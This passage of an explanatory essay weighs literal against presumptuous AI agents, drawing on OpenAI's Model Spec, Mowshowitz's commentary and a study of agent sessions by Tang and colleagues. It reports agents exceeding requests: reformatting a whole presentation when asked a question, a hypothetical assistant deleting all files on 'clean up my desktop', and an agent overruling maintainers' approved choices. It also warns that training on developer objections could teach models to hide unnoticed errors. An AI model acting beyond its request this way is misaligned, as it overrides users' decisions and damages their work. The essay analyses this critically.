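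According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model that follows instructions only literally "fails to use its capabilities where they are most needed", in cases that people didn't fully anticipate. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces that person's judgment with its own. Under the Spec, the model should raise relevant considerations and help the user reflect, without treating its prediction of what the user might eventually decide as a decision already made. Mowshowitz reports that when a request is ambiguous, the model should try to satisfy every plausible reading and ask for clarification when it needs to. Writing the spending page through `data` satisfies both readings of the shop's code.

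In the web shop, an agent that took the request too literally would query the database directly because the request didn't forbid it. If it presumed too much, it might move the nightly stock report's queries into `data` as well, assuming the maintainers would want the whole shop to be consistent. But the maintainers had approved the report's direct queries, so the agent would be overruling a decision it didn't know about.

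Tang and colleagues describe a small case in which an agent assumed too much. A developer asked why the second slide of a presentation was in landscape format. The agent took this as a complaint and changed the format of the whole document, but the developer wanted every slide in widescreen landscape. Answering the question would have been enough. In 39% of the episodes where an agent went beyond the request, it had also misread what the developer wanted.

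OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) has a similar example with higher stakes, where a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. Under the Spec, the assistant should consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and ask clarifying questions as appropriate. The calculation above does this with numbers. A question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the agent does and a wrong guess would have serious enough consequences.

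Few people would want all their files deleted, though, so the example gives little guidance for a case like the 12% rule. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the new examples in the 2026 version have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once and don't show what the model should do in difficult cases.

Both documents describe what the companies are aiming for. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, notes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and adds that only using the models can show how well they follow it. Tang and colleagues' sessions can't be used to test this for the new version because the sessions ended six months before OpenAI published it.

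Session logs could, however, affect how future models balance the two risks. Tang and colleagues propose running their analysis continuously on live sessions, partly to provide signals for improving models. But developers probably notice presumption more easily than literalness. A developer can see an unrequested change in the patch and object to it, but nothing looks unusual when the agent has overlooked a convention. A model trained to avoid objections could therefore learn to stop reformatting people's slides but keep querying the shop's database directly.
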